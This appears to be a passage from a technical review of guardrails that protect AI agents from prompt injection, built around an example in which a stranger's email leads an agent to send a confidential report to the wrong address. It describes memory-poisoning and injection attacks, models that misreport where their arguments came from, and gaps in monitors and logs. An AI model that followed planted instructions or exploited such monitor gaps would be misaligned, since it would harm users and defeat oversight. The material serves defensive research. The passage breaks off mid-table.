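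Most of these entries would look the same for a legitimate email to a client. Three of them together make the call suspicious: the user named Dana as the recipient, the address is not hers, and a stranger supplied it. If Dana had sent an honest email giving a new address, the source entry would change but most of the others would not.

The comparison in the table also assumes that the software has looked Dana up in the user's contacts. The request contains a name and the call contains an address, so without that lookup the auditor knows only that the report is going to some outside address, which might be Dana's.

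The source entry is the hardest to fill in because the model wrote the whole call, and the software can't directly observe which part of the model's context the address came from. TokenWall's definition also gives each flow a single source, but the address and the attachment came from different places. A designer who follows the definition strictly needs a second record for the attachment.

### When the model supplies the fields

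Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, avoid the single-source problem by recording every argument separately. Each entry has the form (a, v, s, d), where a is the argument's name and v its value. The source set s lists the places the value came from, which can be the user's prompt or any earlier tool call. The last item, d, is "verbatim" if the agent copied the value, "derived" if it worked the value out from its sources and "generated" if it made the value up. The misaddressed call would give two entries:

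- (to, outside address, {mailbox search}, verbatim)
- (attachment, July report, {file search}, verbatim)

The developer decides in advance which tools count as trusted sources. For example, a contacts lookup is trusted, but a tool that reads incoming email is not.

The agent's own model reports s and d, and an attacker may already have misled that model. Agent-Sentry collects the reports by adding instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra required fields to every tool, then strips those fields before the tool runs. This works without modifying the model or the tools, but a model that has followed the stranger's email may report that the address came from the user. Agent-Sentry's instructions for its language-model judge describe this as a known attack pattern.

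Agent-Sentry uses ordinary code to partly compensate for relying on the model to report its own sources. If the reported source matches no earlier step, the software labels it unknown and treats it as hostile. It also searches the raw text of untrusted tool results for each argument's value, so it finds an address copied from the stranger's email even if the model reported a different source. Because the search finds only exact copies, it misses values that the model reworded or assembled from parts. Sequeira and colleagues accept that their checks reduce the dependence on self-reporting but don't remove it.

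*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lets the model explain its call but gives the explanation no authority. The model fills in a form with the purpose of the call, the tool, the expected effect, the risk, its uncertainty and any untrusted content involved. A server then compares these claims with facts it holds independently, including a certificate of what the user asked for, a registry of tools, the current policy and the actual arguments.

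For a numerical limit, the rule is

amount in the call ≤ amount the model declares ≤ amount the user's request allows

Suppose the user asks for 50 customer records and the agent tries to export 500. The first inequality fails if the model declares 50, and the second fails if it declares 500. The excessive call therefore fails the audit whether or not the model describes it accurately.

Each comparison results in a match, a soft problem, a hard contradiction or an unknown. A hard contradiction stops the call, while a soft problem or an unknown sends the call for review. No explanation can loosen a restriction that other controls impose.

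Zhu and Wang tested this on 136 scenarios of their own, 96 of which contained a hard contradiction. When the server checked only that the form was complete and well formed, it allowed 55 of the 96. Also comparing the form with the call's arguments reduced this to 35, and comparing it with all the server's facts reduced it to zero. The zero means little by itself, because the same rules defined the right answers. The two partial checks are more informative, because they show how many forms can pass a check and still contradict the server's facts.

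The comparison prevented no additional attacks among 12 adapted from AgentDojo. The tools were already marked as high-risk, so every call would have gone to review without it. The full check only changed the decision from "review" to "deny".

The approach also depends on models being able to fill in the form. In a small trial of four hosted models, two produced a valid explanation on all 24 first attempts, while Nemotron 3 Nano did so on only two. These were small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones would probably do better, but a deployment that relies on a weak model could send much of its legitimate work to review.

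### When a field is missing

A gap in the record is dangerous if the software fills it with a convenient assumption. An empty source field could mean that the user typed the value, that a stranger supplied it, or that the logging failed. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the model's assertion may not replace a missing fact, and an unknown never counts as a match. The server applies the rule field by field, so a missing policy record doesn't hide a contradiction in the recipient field.

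This is safer than guessing, but it gives reviewers more work. If the contacts server is down and every recipient becomes unknown, every email has to wait for a person to review it. TokenWall has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to send difficult cases to a larger model when it lacks enough information about origin or authorisation.

### Deciding now and reconstructing later

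The record supporting a decision is complete before the action happens, so it can't show the result. An investigator checking whether the July report reached the stranger needs the decision, the result and a reliable link between them. The link is necessary because two attempts to send the same file may overlap, and their results may come back out of order.

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event format for this second use. Its 13 event types include content entering the agent, memory operations, guardrail decisions and the effect itself. Every event has an identifier, a time, an actor and a payload, and can refer to the events that led to it. Effects fall into five families: running code, writing files, sending data out, querying databases and calling privileged tools. An effect's family does not imply harm, since saving an authorised report and overwriting a system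 file are both file writes.

The format records each effect as two events, one for the attempt and one for the outcome, which can be executed, failed, blocked or unknown. Both events carry the same call identifier, and a retry gets a new one. If the outcome event is missing, AgentTriage never counts the action as successful.

In one test, the researchers asked Goose, an open-source agent, to write a short marker to a protected file. The record linked the request to an attempted write and then to a completed one. The marker appeared in both the request and the file, but AgentTriage left the origin of the file's content unverified because no component had recorded which part of the request supplied it.

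That is stricter than Agent-Sentry's text search. Before an action, a chance match between an argument and an untrusted email triggers an extra check, but in an investigation it could lead people to blame the wrong email for the damage. Wang and colleagues similarly warn in their survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, that one step following another does not establish that the second depended on the first.

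Ying and colleagues tested the format on five agent systems. Three provided their own call identifiers. The researchers' software had to create them for the other two, so those links are only as reliable as that software. On 120 cases, AgentTriage's account was correct in every required respect 85.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a language model that judged the same records. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's individual claims lacked proper support. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so anyone with the same records and policy can recompute its conclusions.

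People determined the correct answers by reading the same recorded evidence as AgentTriage. The scores therefore measure how well AgentTriage interprets a record, and both the software and the people grading it would miss an action that left no event.

The two uses also conflict over how much to keep. TokenWall's exact copy of the payload is useful to an investigator, but a log of such copies becomes a second store of confidential material. Zhu and Wang keep normalised values, comparison results and digests (short fingerprints computed from the original data). A digest can confirm that a document is the one the server checked, but nobody can recover the document from it. Their record can be re-evaluated only while the underlying facts remain available elsewhere. It also lacks the fields identifying the user and session that an investigator would need in a system with many users.

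### When someone can alter the record

TokenWall's threat model assumes that an attacker can't change its logs or metadata. Aegis, the interceptor that pauses an agent while a server checks its calls, instead tries to make later changes detectable. It passes each record through a hash function, which produces a short string that changes if the record changes. The input includes the previous record's hash:

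hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old record alters its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Aegis also signs each hash with the agent's key, so an intruder without the key can't recompute the chain and pass it off as genuine.

Yuan and colleagues say that changing any entry breaks the chain, but the simplified code they publish hashes only the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the decision. If the full software does the same, someone with access to the database could change "block" to "allow" without breaking the chain. Such a log should also hash the decision, the policy version and the reviewer's response.

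A hash chain has other limits. Someone can delete the newest records without being detected, because the shorter chain is still valid, unless another party has kept a copy of the latest hash. Whoever controls the signing key can rewrite the whole log. These gaps matter most when the company that runs the agent also keeps the log and an outsider has to rely on it. Even so, Aegis goes further than the tracing systems Wang and colleagues compared, which did not report signing their records or protecting them against later changes.

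A signature also cannot correct a record that was wrong from the start. The same survey distinguishes between links that the running software records directly, links that someone infers afterwards, and links that the agent merely declares, which it ranks as weakest. If a misled model reports that the user supplied the stranger's address, a signed log will preserve that false report unchanged. Aegis avoids this error only because its published records have no source field. They contain the tool, the arguments, the matched patterns and the decision, so an investigator could prove that the agent tried to send the July report to the outside address, but not how the address got into the call.

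## How does a guardrail turn the record into a decision?

The record of the misaddressed email contains several reasons for suspicion, but it triggers none of the hard rules in TokenWall's precheck. TokenWall therefore has a small language model judge whether the call should run, limits what the model's answer can do with ordinary code, and passes doubtful cases to a larger model.

### From precheck to enforcement

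TokenWall handles each flow in five steps:

1. The precheck blocks the flow if a hard rule applies.
2. A small local model, Qwen3-4B, reads the compact record along with the precheck's evidence. It returns a structured report containing a decision and, if needed, a safer wording.
3. The software checks any rewrite. A valid one replaces the payload for the remaining steps, and an invalid one stops the flow.
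4. The software tests the report against fixed thresholds and a list of conditions. If too much risk or doubt remains, it sends the flow to the larger model.
5. The software enforces the larger model's decision if there is one, and otherwise the small model's.

Neither model can run a tool. The larger model receives the original flow, the current version, the precheck's evidence, the small model's report and the reasons for escalation. It judges whether the current version could still do harm at the sink, even if the small model has already removed something. No other model reviews the larger model's rewrites, but the software still checks their format and applies the fixed rules.

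Both models choose from the same four decisions:

- **Allow** lets a clearly safe flow continue unchanged.
- **Rewrite** removes, masks or labels the risky part and lets the rest continue.
- **Defer** asks a person about a flow that may be legitimate but needs explicit authorisation or a choice.
- **Block** stops a flow that is clearly a violation, or that remains unsafe after an attempted repair.

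TokenWall fails closed, so the software also stops a flow if the auditor's report is malformed or doesn't arrive in time. If such a failure counted as approval, an attacker could get a flow approved with text that only confused or delayed the auditor. However, legitimate work also stops when the auditor crashes or is overloaded.

### What the scores mean

The auditor's report contains five scores between 0 and 1. Risk is the auditor's estimate of how dangerous the flow is, and uncertainty is how uncertain that estimate is. Exploitability rates how easily an attacker could use the content at its sink, and impact rates the harm that would follow. Rewrite completeness rates how fully a rewrite removed the problem. The report also lists the types of risk that remain, such as an ambiguous recipient, along with evidence from the record. A yes-or-no field lets the auditor request the larger model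 directly.

A language model writes these numbers as text, so a risk of 0.50 does not mean that half of such flows are attacks. The numbers are useful only if riskier flows tend to get higher scores.

*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a guardrail whose judge receives only the tool call and up to 500 characters of context. The judge labels the call "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and the software converts these labels to fixed risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85, which add no information. An uncertain call goes to a further check of whether the user's request or an injection caused it. TokenWall's separate scores, by contrast, can distinguish a flow that is probably harmless but hard to judge from one that clearly carries moderate risk.

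### Running the July report through the thresholds

TokenWall fixed its thresholds before testing. Suppose the small auditor gives the misaddressed report a risk of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.40. These scores are invented but plausible, because the address is an outside one and the auditor can't determine whether Dana uses it. "Residual risk" in the table is the risk remaining after any rewrite.

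| Rule | Published threshold | The July report |
|---|---|---|
| Allow locally | Risk at most 0.20, uncertainty at most 0.25, residual risk at most 0.20 | Too risky and too uncertain |
| Block locally | Risk at least 0.75, uncertainty at most 0.30 | Not risky enough and too uncertain |
| Defer locally | Risk at least 0.55, uncertainty at most 0.35 | Not risky enough and too uncertain |
| Accept a rewrite as complete | Completeness at least 0.90, residual risk at most 0.15, uncertainty at most 0.25 | Too uncertain |
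| High uncertainty | At least 0.35 | Met |
| Grey zone | Risk from 0.35, exploitability from 0.50, residual risk from 0.25 | Met for risk |

The small auditor can't settle this flow, and its uncertainty alone is enough for TokenWall to escalate it. TokenWall would also escalate the call whether it classified it as a capability flow or an authority flow. It escalates capability flows that disclose material externally, and authority flows in which the destination doesn't match or the recipient has changed.

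The larger model can't allow the call while the address remains unexplained. It also can't repair the call by inserting Dana's address, because TokenWall's rules forbid a rewrite from inferring a missing identifier. Deleting the address would leave an email with no recipient. The model would most likely defer, and the user would then have to confirm the outside address before the report goes out.

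With different scores, the small auditor could have decided by itself. It could block the call at a risk of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20, or allow it if both were 0.10 and the residual risk was also low. Allowing the call is dangerous if the stranger's email has misled the auditor, because the same mistaken judgement produces both the low risk and the low uncertainty.

The rules also leave a gap. A flow with a risk of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.20 is too risky for a clear local allow but below the grey zone. If no other condition escalates it, the published procedure enforces whatever the small auditor decided.

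*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that sends far fewer actions to a model than TokenWall, whose small model reads every flow that the hard rules don't stop. In ClawSentry, fixed rules handle most actions, a model reviews the ambiguous ones, and a read-only agent investigates the hardest. Of the actions that reach the rules, 13.8% go on to a model and 1.37% reach the agent. This saves money, but the rules have to recognise which actions are ambiguous.

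ClawSentry also keeps a record of the actions it has blocked during a session. If an agent tries to achieve a blocked effect with another tool, ClawSentry can compare the new attempt with the old one. TokenWall's auditor doesn't receive the session history, so it could block the email to the outside address and then have to judge an upload of the same report without knowing about the blocked email.

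### Results on CIK-Bench

The TokenWall paper compares the guardrail with several others on CIK-Bench, the set of attacks on the personal agent OpenClaw. The most informative comparison is with ClawKeeper, whose attack success rate was closest to TokenWall's.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines safety instructions for the working agent, a plugin that enforces fixed rules, and a second OpenClaw agent called the Watcher. The plugin streams the session to the Watcher, which can pause the run and have the working agent ask the user for confirmation. An instruction that hijacks the working agent can't simply uninstall the Watcher, because it runs as a separate process.

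| Measure | TokenWall | ClawKeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| Attack cases deferred to a person | 33.0% | 69.3% |
| Time per attack case | 16.9 s | 64.3 s |
| Benign cases passed | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| Benign cases deferred to a person | 0% | 66.7% |
| Time per benign case | 0.69 s | 5.75 s |

The attack success rates are based on a language model's judgements, not counts of actual harm. Weighted by case, the rates that Wang and colleagues measured on unprotected agents in the original study average about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

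The two guardrails differ in attack success by about two cases out of 88, too few to establish which is better on that measure. They differ much more in deferrals and speed.

Deferring a case to a human reviewer counts as stopping the attack, which assumes that the reviewer refuses. TokenWall deferred 29 attack cases and ClawKeeper about 61. If reviewers wrongly approved one in ten of these, the attack success rate would rise to about 16% for TokenWall and about 22% for ClawKeeper. TokenWall therefore depends less on careful reviewers than ClawKeeper does.

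The 16.9-second average combines very short and very long checks. The small auditor takes about one second per attack case, a delay most users would hardly notice. But 15.9% of the cases also go to the larger model, and those must take roughly 100 seconds on average to produce the overall figure.

The 88 cases also include 12 with no planted content. Published rates for another defence fit groups of 36, 26 and 26 cases, which suggests the designers counted these 12 together with the 24 attacks on the agent's knowledge. If all 11 successes came from the 76 cases with planted content, the success rate among those would be 14.5%.

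### What the benign cases test

TokenWall passed 37 of the 38 benign cases (97.4%) without asking a person for approval. The pass rate understates this result because it also counts cases that a person had to approve. ClawSec, another guardrail in the comparison, had the same pass rate but deferred every case. OpenGuardrails passed all 38 almost instantly, but 45.5% of attacks succeeded against it.

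However, the benign cases cover a narrow range of work. In the original study, the matched benign prompts were legitimate updates to the agent's memory and identity files, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. The instructions for TokenWall's auditor include specific advice to allow ordinary updates that the metadata marks as authorised by the owner. The result is weaker evidence about everyday actions such as emailing a report to a client.

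Legitimate updates are still a hard test, which simpler defences fail. Wang and colleagues instructed the agent to wait for approval before changing those files. Accepted injections fell from an average of 87.0% to 5.0%, but accepted legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less depending on the model, because the agents could not distinguish them from injections.

TokenWall can use the metadata to separate them, but it is unclear how the test assigned that metadata. CIK-Bench delivers its prompts through Telegram, a channel the owner uses to talk to the agent. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that attackers can use the owner's channel, because a user's request to edit a configuration file is hard to call harmful. They limit attackers to acting through content in the agent's environment, such as emails and web pages.

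If CIK-Bench's attacks and benign updates arrive through the same channel, the auditor can't tell them apart by their true origin. Labelling only the benign updates as authorised would give away much of the answer. If both were labelled as authorised, the test would be harder than detecting most real injections, where the metadata can at least record that a stranger wrote the text.

### ClawKeeper in other tests

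Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks of their own, including prompt injection, dangerous commands and malicious add-ons. Two people reviewed each run, and ClawKeeper defended successfully in 85–90% of cases, depending on the category. Although ClawKeeper's results vary widely between studies, this is close to its result in TokenWall's comparison.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for attacks that plant a plausible claim in the agent's memory, such as a rule about where to forward messages, and take effect when a later task uses it. With the Watcher in place, 82 of 120 attacks succeeded, compared with 97 of 120 without a defence.

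Ma and colleagues adapted only ClawKeeper's Watcher, using it to monitor what the agent writes to memory, and the agent ran on a different model. The result therefore doesn't measure ClawKeeper as a whole, but it does show that a guardrail that stops 85% of one set of attacks may stop few of another. TokenWall has no comparable result from outside its own team.

### What happens when a part is removed

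TokenWall's designers removed parts of the system one at a time and ran the attacks again. Without the larger model, the attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 20.4%, or about seven more successful attacks. Removing the small auditor sent 94.3% of cases to the larger model and raised the time per case to 74.7 seconds, without reducing the attack success rate. Without rewriting, more cases went to people and to the larger model, because the small auditor could no longer repair a flow.

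Sending every case straight to the larger model gave the lowest attack success. The designers rejected this option because of its cost, but an organisation protecting payments might accept the wait.

They also varied the size of the small auditor. The larger model, the thresholds and the judge stayed the same.

| Auditor | Attack success | Sent to the larger model | Benign cases passed | Auditor's own time | Total time |
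|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 38.6% | 92.1% | 0.69 s | 37.0 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 15.9% | 97.4% | 1.01 s | 16.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 17.2% | 97.4% | 2.16 s | 18.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 3.50 s | 16.2 s |

The smallest auditor is the fastest by itself but makes the system slower, because it escalates more than twice as many cases as the 4B model. The designers chose the 4B model as the best compromise, although on these figures the 14B model allows fewer attacks and takes slightly less time in total. The 14B model needs a more powerful machine and adds about 2.5 seconds to each case that the small auditor settles alone. That delay matters most for an agent that makes many routine calls.

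In the last set of tests, the designers changed how much the auditor had to report.

| Auditor's output | Attack success | Sent to the larger model | Benign cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 19.3% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Decision only | 26.1% | 0% | 97.4% |
| Decision and risk | 22.7% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Decision, risk and uncertainty | 22.7% | 83.0% | 97.4% |
| With types of remaining risk added | 22.7% | 71.6% | 97.4% |
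| Full report | 12.5% | 15.9% | 97.4% |

Free-text reports are unusable because the software could not parse 98.9% of them. It can parse a report that contains only a decision, but it then has no scores to compare with its thresholds, so it never escalates. When the report also includes a risk score, the software escalates more than 80% of cases. Only the full report, which adds exploitability, impact and rewrite completeness, keeps both attack success and escalation low. The designers say this is because it gives the software enough detail to choose which cases to escalate.

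### Why a rewrite can leave the attack working

Rewriting can stop an attack without stopping the task. The designers used attacks and matched benign flows to compare several ways of handling flows that looked repairable.

| Treatment | Attacks still usable | Benign meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Delete text that matches fixed patterns | 59.3% | 100% |
| Rewrite by the small auditor | 33.3% | 100% |
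| Rewrite by the larger model | 11.1% | 75% |
| Defer or block without rewriting | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 27 attack flows. If so, the small auditor left nine of them usable and the larger model left three.

Pattern matching does worst because it removes only text that looks dangerous, such as a password or a command, and an attack can also work through a statement that looks like an ordinary fact. Suppose a stranger sends an email to try to add a note to the agent's memory, saying that monthly reports go to an outside address and that there is no need to mention this. An auditor that deletes only the request for secrecy leaves the address, which would later misdirect the report.

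The small auditor is instructed to preserve whatever the task needs, which favors small cuts of this kind. In this test, it never deleted benign content unnecessarily. The larger model cut more, which removed more attacks but also damaged a quarter of the benign flows. In the example above, deleting every unfamiliar address from the agent's notes would stop the attack but also remove Dana's real new address.

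TokenWall is supposed to send incomplete rewrites to the larger model, so these rates do not mean that a third of rewritten attacks get through. But the same auditor writes the rewrite and scores its completeness, so if it missed the outside address, it may well give the rewrite a high score. For writes to memory and other persistent files, TokenWall therefore instructs the auditor to request the larger model unless the rewrite has removed every instruction about future behaviour and every change of destination.

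### Results that are hard to reconcile

TokenWall's designers also examined whether the auditor's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. They grouped the 73 attack cases that reached the small auditor by its highest uncertainty score, then compared the full system with what would have happened if the small auditor had decided alone. Converting their percentages into cases gives these numbers:

| Uncertainty | Cases | Attacks that succeed with the small auditor alone | Attacks that succeed with full TokenWall |
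|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 73 | 45 | 9 |

The small auditor alone would fail in 45 of 73 cases, or 62%. But when the designers removed the larger model and ran what they also called a "small-only" system, only 20.4% of attacks succeeded, about 18 of 88. The different totals can't explain the gap, because even if all 15 cases missing from the table were safe, the failure rate would still be 51% (45 of 88).

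The designers describe the figures in the table as a counterfactual for cases that reached the auditor. They take the high failure rates as evidence that uncertainty is a useful warning, but do not compare them with the 20.4%. One possible explanation for the difference is that the counterfactual used the auditor's raw decisions, while the system without the larger model kept some other protection, such as deferring doubtful cases to people.

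The full system prevented 36 of the 45 failures, but it called the larger model in only about 14 attack cases. Even if every call prevented a failure, something else must have prevented at least about 22.

The table also supports the uncertainty score less strongly than the designers suggest. The ten cases with the lowest scores contained no failures. Above 0.2, however, the failure rate was 76% in the lower group and 68% in the higher one, so a higher score no longer meant a greater chance of error. TokenWall lets the small auditor block at an uncertainty of up to 0.30 and defer at up to 0.35, and both limits fall within the group with the 76% failure rate.

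The table also omits two successful attacks. An attack success rate of 12.5% means 11 successes in 88 cases, but the table contains nine. The other two would have to be among the 15 cases that never reached the small auditor. Under the published procedure, a flow skips the auditor only when a hard rule blocks it, so these attacks may have taken a path on which TokenWall created no record.

The tests of output format raise a similar problem. Nearly every free-text report was malformed, so if malformed reports always stopped the flow, at most one or two attacks could have succeeded. Instead, 19.3% of attacks succeeded and 34.2% of benign cases passed. Another odd result is that attack success was 22.7% when over 80% of cases went to the larger model, although sending it every case gave the best result. The designers call this experiment a replay, so it may have reused recorded outputs and handled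 errors differently from the live system.

Some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of cases. The 14B auditor's 9.7% would be 8.5 of 88 attacks, and ClawKeeper's 66.7% would be 25.3 of 38 benign cases. The 9.7% could be an average over repeated runs, and the 66.7% could come from a smaller set of cases.

The main discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to run TokenWall without the larger model, for example to keep confidential reports on their own machines. About a fifth of these attacks would succeed if one result applies, and more than half if the other does.

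## How can a guardrail tell where an argument came from?

TokenWall's two auditors judge a record after other software has filled in its source field. The finished call doesn't show where the model got an argument such as an address, so a guardrail has to work this out from other evidence. The methods range from noting which tool call came first to running the agent again on altered text.

### The order of events

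The simplest evidence is the sequence of tool calls. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe a guardrail that denies an external write when it follows a sensitive read. The rule applies when four conditions hold:

1. One call reads sensitive data.
2. Another call changes something on an external service.
3. The read comes before the change.
4. No exception permits this kind of flow.

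In the worked example for ToolGuardian, an agent reads records with a database tool and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless, and the task authorises each call. ToolGuardian still denies the combination, because the update could carry the records outside the company.

ToolGuardian's rule doesn't check whether the data an agent has read ends up in its later tool call. An agent that reads customer records and then marks an unrelated GitHub task as finished still meets the rule's conditions, so ToolGuardian would stop that call unless someone had written an exception.

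A rule based on the order of tool calls can't distinguish the email to Dana from the one with the swapped recipient, because both follow a read of the same confidential file. If outgoing mail counts as an external write, the rule denies both emails, and adding an exception for emailing reports allows both.

The rule has an advantage over finer methods because it still works if the model summarises, translates or encodes the data between the two calls, which can defeat a search for copied text. Its decisions are also easy to review. Ravindran and Deochake write their policies in a logic language called Answer Set Programming. A solver derives every conclusion that follows from the stated facts and rules, so a reviewer can see which facts led to a denial.

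ToolGuardian collects these facts about what each tool can do from the tool's description, its system calls, trial runs in a controlled environment and, where available, its source code. It also uses them to decide whether to admit a tool. In a test on 16 tools, half of them with malicious code added, ToolGuardian made 14 correct decisions using the first three kinds of evidence, although it admitted every benign tool only with restrictions. Adding source code analysis reduced the number of correct decisions to 13, because it revealed powerful functions in benign tools as well.

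ToolGuardian, which checks running agents, classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they treat this as a test of the implementation, not of wider coverage. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations of calls from a version of the policy written as ordinary code. The reduced policy still classified all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows.

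### Labels that travel with values

A more precise method labels data when it enters the system and carries the labels along, as Denning proposed for ordinary programs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the system combines data, it also combines the labels, an operation written ⊔:

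trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Dana, Priya} ⊔ {Priya} = {Dana, Priya} ∩ {Priya} = {Priya}

The second line means that if Dana and Priya may read the July report but only Priya may read the salary file, a summary of both may go only to Priya.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two examples:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
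- **Confidentiality:** data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is on its list of readers.

Either policy would stop the misaddressed report, since the address came from an untrusted email and the stranger isn't on the report's list of readers. The confidentiality policy works here even if the software has wrongly labelled the address as trusted. But if the list identifies people by address, the policy also stops a legitimate email to Dana's new address until someone adds that address to the list.

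As in Denning's scheme, a language model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, so one email from a stranger makes every later call untrusted, including a correct email to Dana. The agent would be safe but could do little after searching its inbox.

FIDES gets around this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. The July report would go through these steps:

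1. The mailbox search returns the stranger's email, which is untrusted. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model looks up Dana in the user's contacts. This source is trusted, so her address appears in the context as usual.
3. The model calls `send_email` with Dana's address and the report. The call and the recipient are both trusted, so the policy allows them.

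The stranger's instruction has no effect because the planning model never reads it. The model can still use the stored text without reading it, for example by forwarding it as the body of a message. A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body.

When a task requires an answer from the hidden text, the planner can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and reply in a fixed format. FIDES adds that format to the label, because a yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit of an attacker's influence, while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted address, although even a yes or no can do damage if it decides whether to pay an invoice.

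### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This property means that if two runs take the same path and start with the same public data but different secrets, they have identical effects on public data, so the secrets haven't been copied into anything an outsider can see.

The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails Dana only when the July figures show a loss, anyone who sees that an email went out learns about the loss. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

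The guarantee also depends on correct labels. An address book that automatically saves the senders of incoming mail contains text from strangers, so labelling it as trusted would let an attacker supply a trusted address.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks still worked against every planner tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text was not enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With the policies off, the extra work of handling variables reduced utility by 6.3%.

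### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text more strictly. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, before the agent has read any email. For the July report, the program might be:

```
address = find_contact("Dana").email
report = find_file("July report")
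send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL and FIDES both follow a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to protect the planner's context from untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls it the Dual LLM pattern.

If the user asks the agent to send the report to the address in Dana's latest email, the program uses a second model without tools to extract the address, and the interpreter records the email as its source. An instruction planted in the email can't add a payment, because the program contains no payment call. It can still corrupt the extracted address, and then only the policy on `send_email` can stop the report from going to the wrong address.

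In 2025, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Other researchers later found larger losses in utility. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of about 20%, and about five times the token use of an undefended agent. When Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard, they also ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 24.7% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 67.0% without a defence. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference from the 2025 result, since CaMeL relies on its planner to write a correct program in advance and GPT-4o-mini is a small model. CaMeL did worse still on tasks that require replanning, completing none of those in AgentDyn.

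### When a model rewords the text

Software can easily preserve a value's label by following copies of the value, but rewording makes this hard. Suppose an agent reads the stranger's email and then writes itself a note that monthly reports now go to an external archive. The note may share few words with the email. Labeling everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted catches this note, but it also marks an unrelated reminder about a dentist's appointment. If the designer tracks only copied text instead, the reminder stays unmarked but the note's origin is lost.

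Costa and colleagues chose broad labels and reduced their drawbacks by hiding the text. They also describe a compromise from other researchers, who identify which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels. But this method still requires working out which messages had an influence, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

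### The agent's own report

Agent-Sentry starts with the model's report of where it got each argument. Because a misled model may report a false source, Sequeira and colleagues treat the report as unverified and pass each action through up to three layers.

**Layer 1** builds a graph that links each argument to the steps that reportedly supplied it, then uses the graph to classify the call. One version computes 17 features of the call and uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to estimate the probability of an attack. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise sends it to the next layer.

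One feature is the length of the longest chain of untrusted sources behind an argument. An address taken directly from the stranger's email has a chain of length one. If the email led the agent to a web page that contained the address, the length is two. Another feature counts the matches from Agent-Sentry's search for values copied from untrusted results. The count excludes values shorter than three characters because they often match by chance.

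The other version of Layer 1 uses 11 hand-written detectors and combines their results into rules found in past runs. One detector checks whether the model attributes a copied value to a trusted source that doesn't contain it, when an earlier untrusted result does. The outside address would fit this pattern if the model attributed it to the contacts list.

Layer 2 is a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from past legitimate runs. A value passes only if it is on the list and came from a trusted source. The source matters because the same address can be right in one task and wrong in another. For example, a list of approved recipients alone can't distinguish between two paired test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to email a colleague named Lily. In the other, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells the agent to email her.

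**Layer 3** is a language-model judge. It reads the user's request, the call, the reported sources, the last few calls and a short excerpt from each untrusted result that supplied a value. It decides whether the value came from content that is normal for the document it appeared in or from a command that doesn't belong there. The stranger's instruction to send the report elsewhere is a command, so the judge should block the call. Sequeira and colleagues accept that this test won't reliably catch a false value in an otherwise normal document, such as a fake invoice.

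### How well Agent-Sentry does

In its main test, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections in AgentDojo and AgentDyn while allowing about 95% of benign runs (the paper gives both 95.1% and 95.4%). That test ran the rule-based version on the same runs that Sequeira and colleagues had used to build its rules, so the other tests are a better guide to how it would do on new tasks.

| Version and test | Injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
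|---|---|---|
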